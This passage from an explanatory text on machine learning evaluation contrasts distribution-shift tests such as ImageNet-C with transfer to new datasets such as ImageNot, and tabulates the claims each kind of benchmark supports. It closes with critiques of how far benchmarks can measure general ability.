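If general ability has a standard deviation of 8 points and the specific strengths each have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between scores on the two test sets is 0.94. Among models with the same general ability, it is zero. Learning problem transfer between the two test sets can therefore be strong even though a method that improves only the specific strength u shows no algorithm transfer.

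The ImageNot comparison transfers only a network's design to a new problem, while the ImageNet-C comparison transfers the trained network. A network tested on ImageNot has also trained on ImageNot, so its training and test data match. A network tested on ImageNet-C has trained only on clean photographs and must handle the noise without further training. ImageNot is thus far from ImageNet in the hierarchy but involves no distribution shift, while ImageNet-C is close to ImageNet but involves a large one. Fang and colleagues draw the same distinction between out-of-distribution tests, which usually apply a trained model unchanged, and transfer learning, which adapts it with new data.

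Their wildlife dataset has one test set from the camera locations used in training and another from new locations. They used only the first, so their slope of 0.11 measures how well designs that do better on ImageNet learn a new problem, not how well they work at new camera locations.

Methods also differ in how widely they help. A ResNet's design helps on many kinds of data, while training on altered pictures helps most when the alterations resemble the test. Fang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one pretrained using AugMix, which had done well on corruptions and paintings. The AugMix version was more accurate on ImageNet (77.5% against 76.1%) but slightly less accurate on the wildlife pictures after ordinary fine-tuning (71.6% against 72.0%).

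Robustness sometimes transfers at least as well as accuracy. AugMix and DeepAugment helped on paintings, whereas designs that do better on ImageNet did not help on X-rays. Salaudeen and Hardt also measured average accuracy over 17 alterations of the test pictures, such as blurring and cropping. On this measure, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet on both ImageNet and ImageNot, so at least this difference in robustness between designs carried over to a very different dataset.

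### Claims that each kind of test can support

What a result means therefore depends on how far the test set moves the learning problem in the hierarchy, whether the test evaluates a trained model or a design, and whether the models had a chance to learn from the new data.

| Kind of test | Claim that a good result supports | Question that remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies, such as ImageNet-C | the trained model copes with these kinds of damage at these strengths | how it copes with other damage or new subjects |
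| New pictures of the same classes, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet | the trained model works on pictures collected in this way | how it does on pictures collected differently |
| Counterexamples, such as HANS | the model does not rely on this shortcut for these sentence patterns | whether it can do the task in general |
| New sources, such as those in WILDS | the trained model works at this hospital or with these cameras | how it does at the next hospital or in another application |
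| A different dataset with new training, such as ImageNot or CheXpert | the design or method is useful for another problem | how the resulting model copes with a shift |
| Agreement between rankings | the better model on one benchmark is usually better on the other | how accurate it is, and whether the benchmarks measure the same ability |

A claim about a whole task, such as image classification, needs good results on several varied learning problems. But Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% of a random sample of 103 machine learning papers from 2016 to 2021 used three datasets or fewer.

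Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that adding datasets still would not justify the broadest claims. In their view, no benchmark can measure general "visual understanding" or "language understanding", because every dataset is finite and tied to a particular context. They also object that developers tend to choose tasks because the data are easy to get, whereas a test of general ability would need tasks chosen systematically, based on a theory of that ability.
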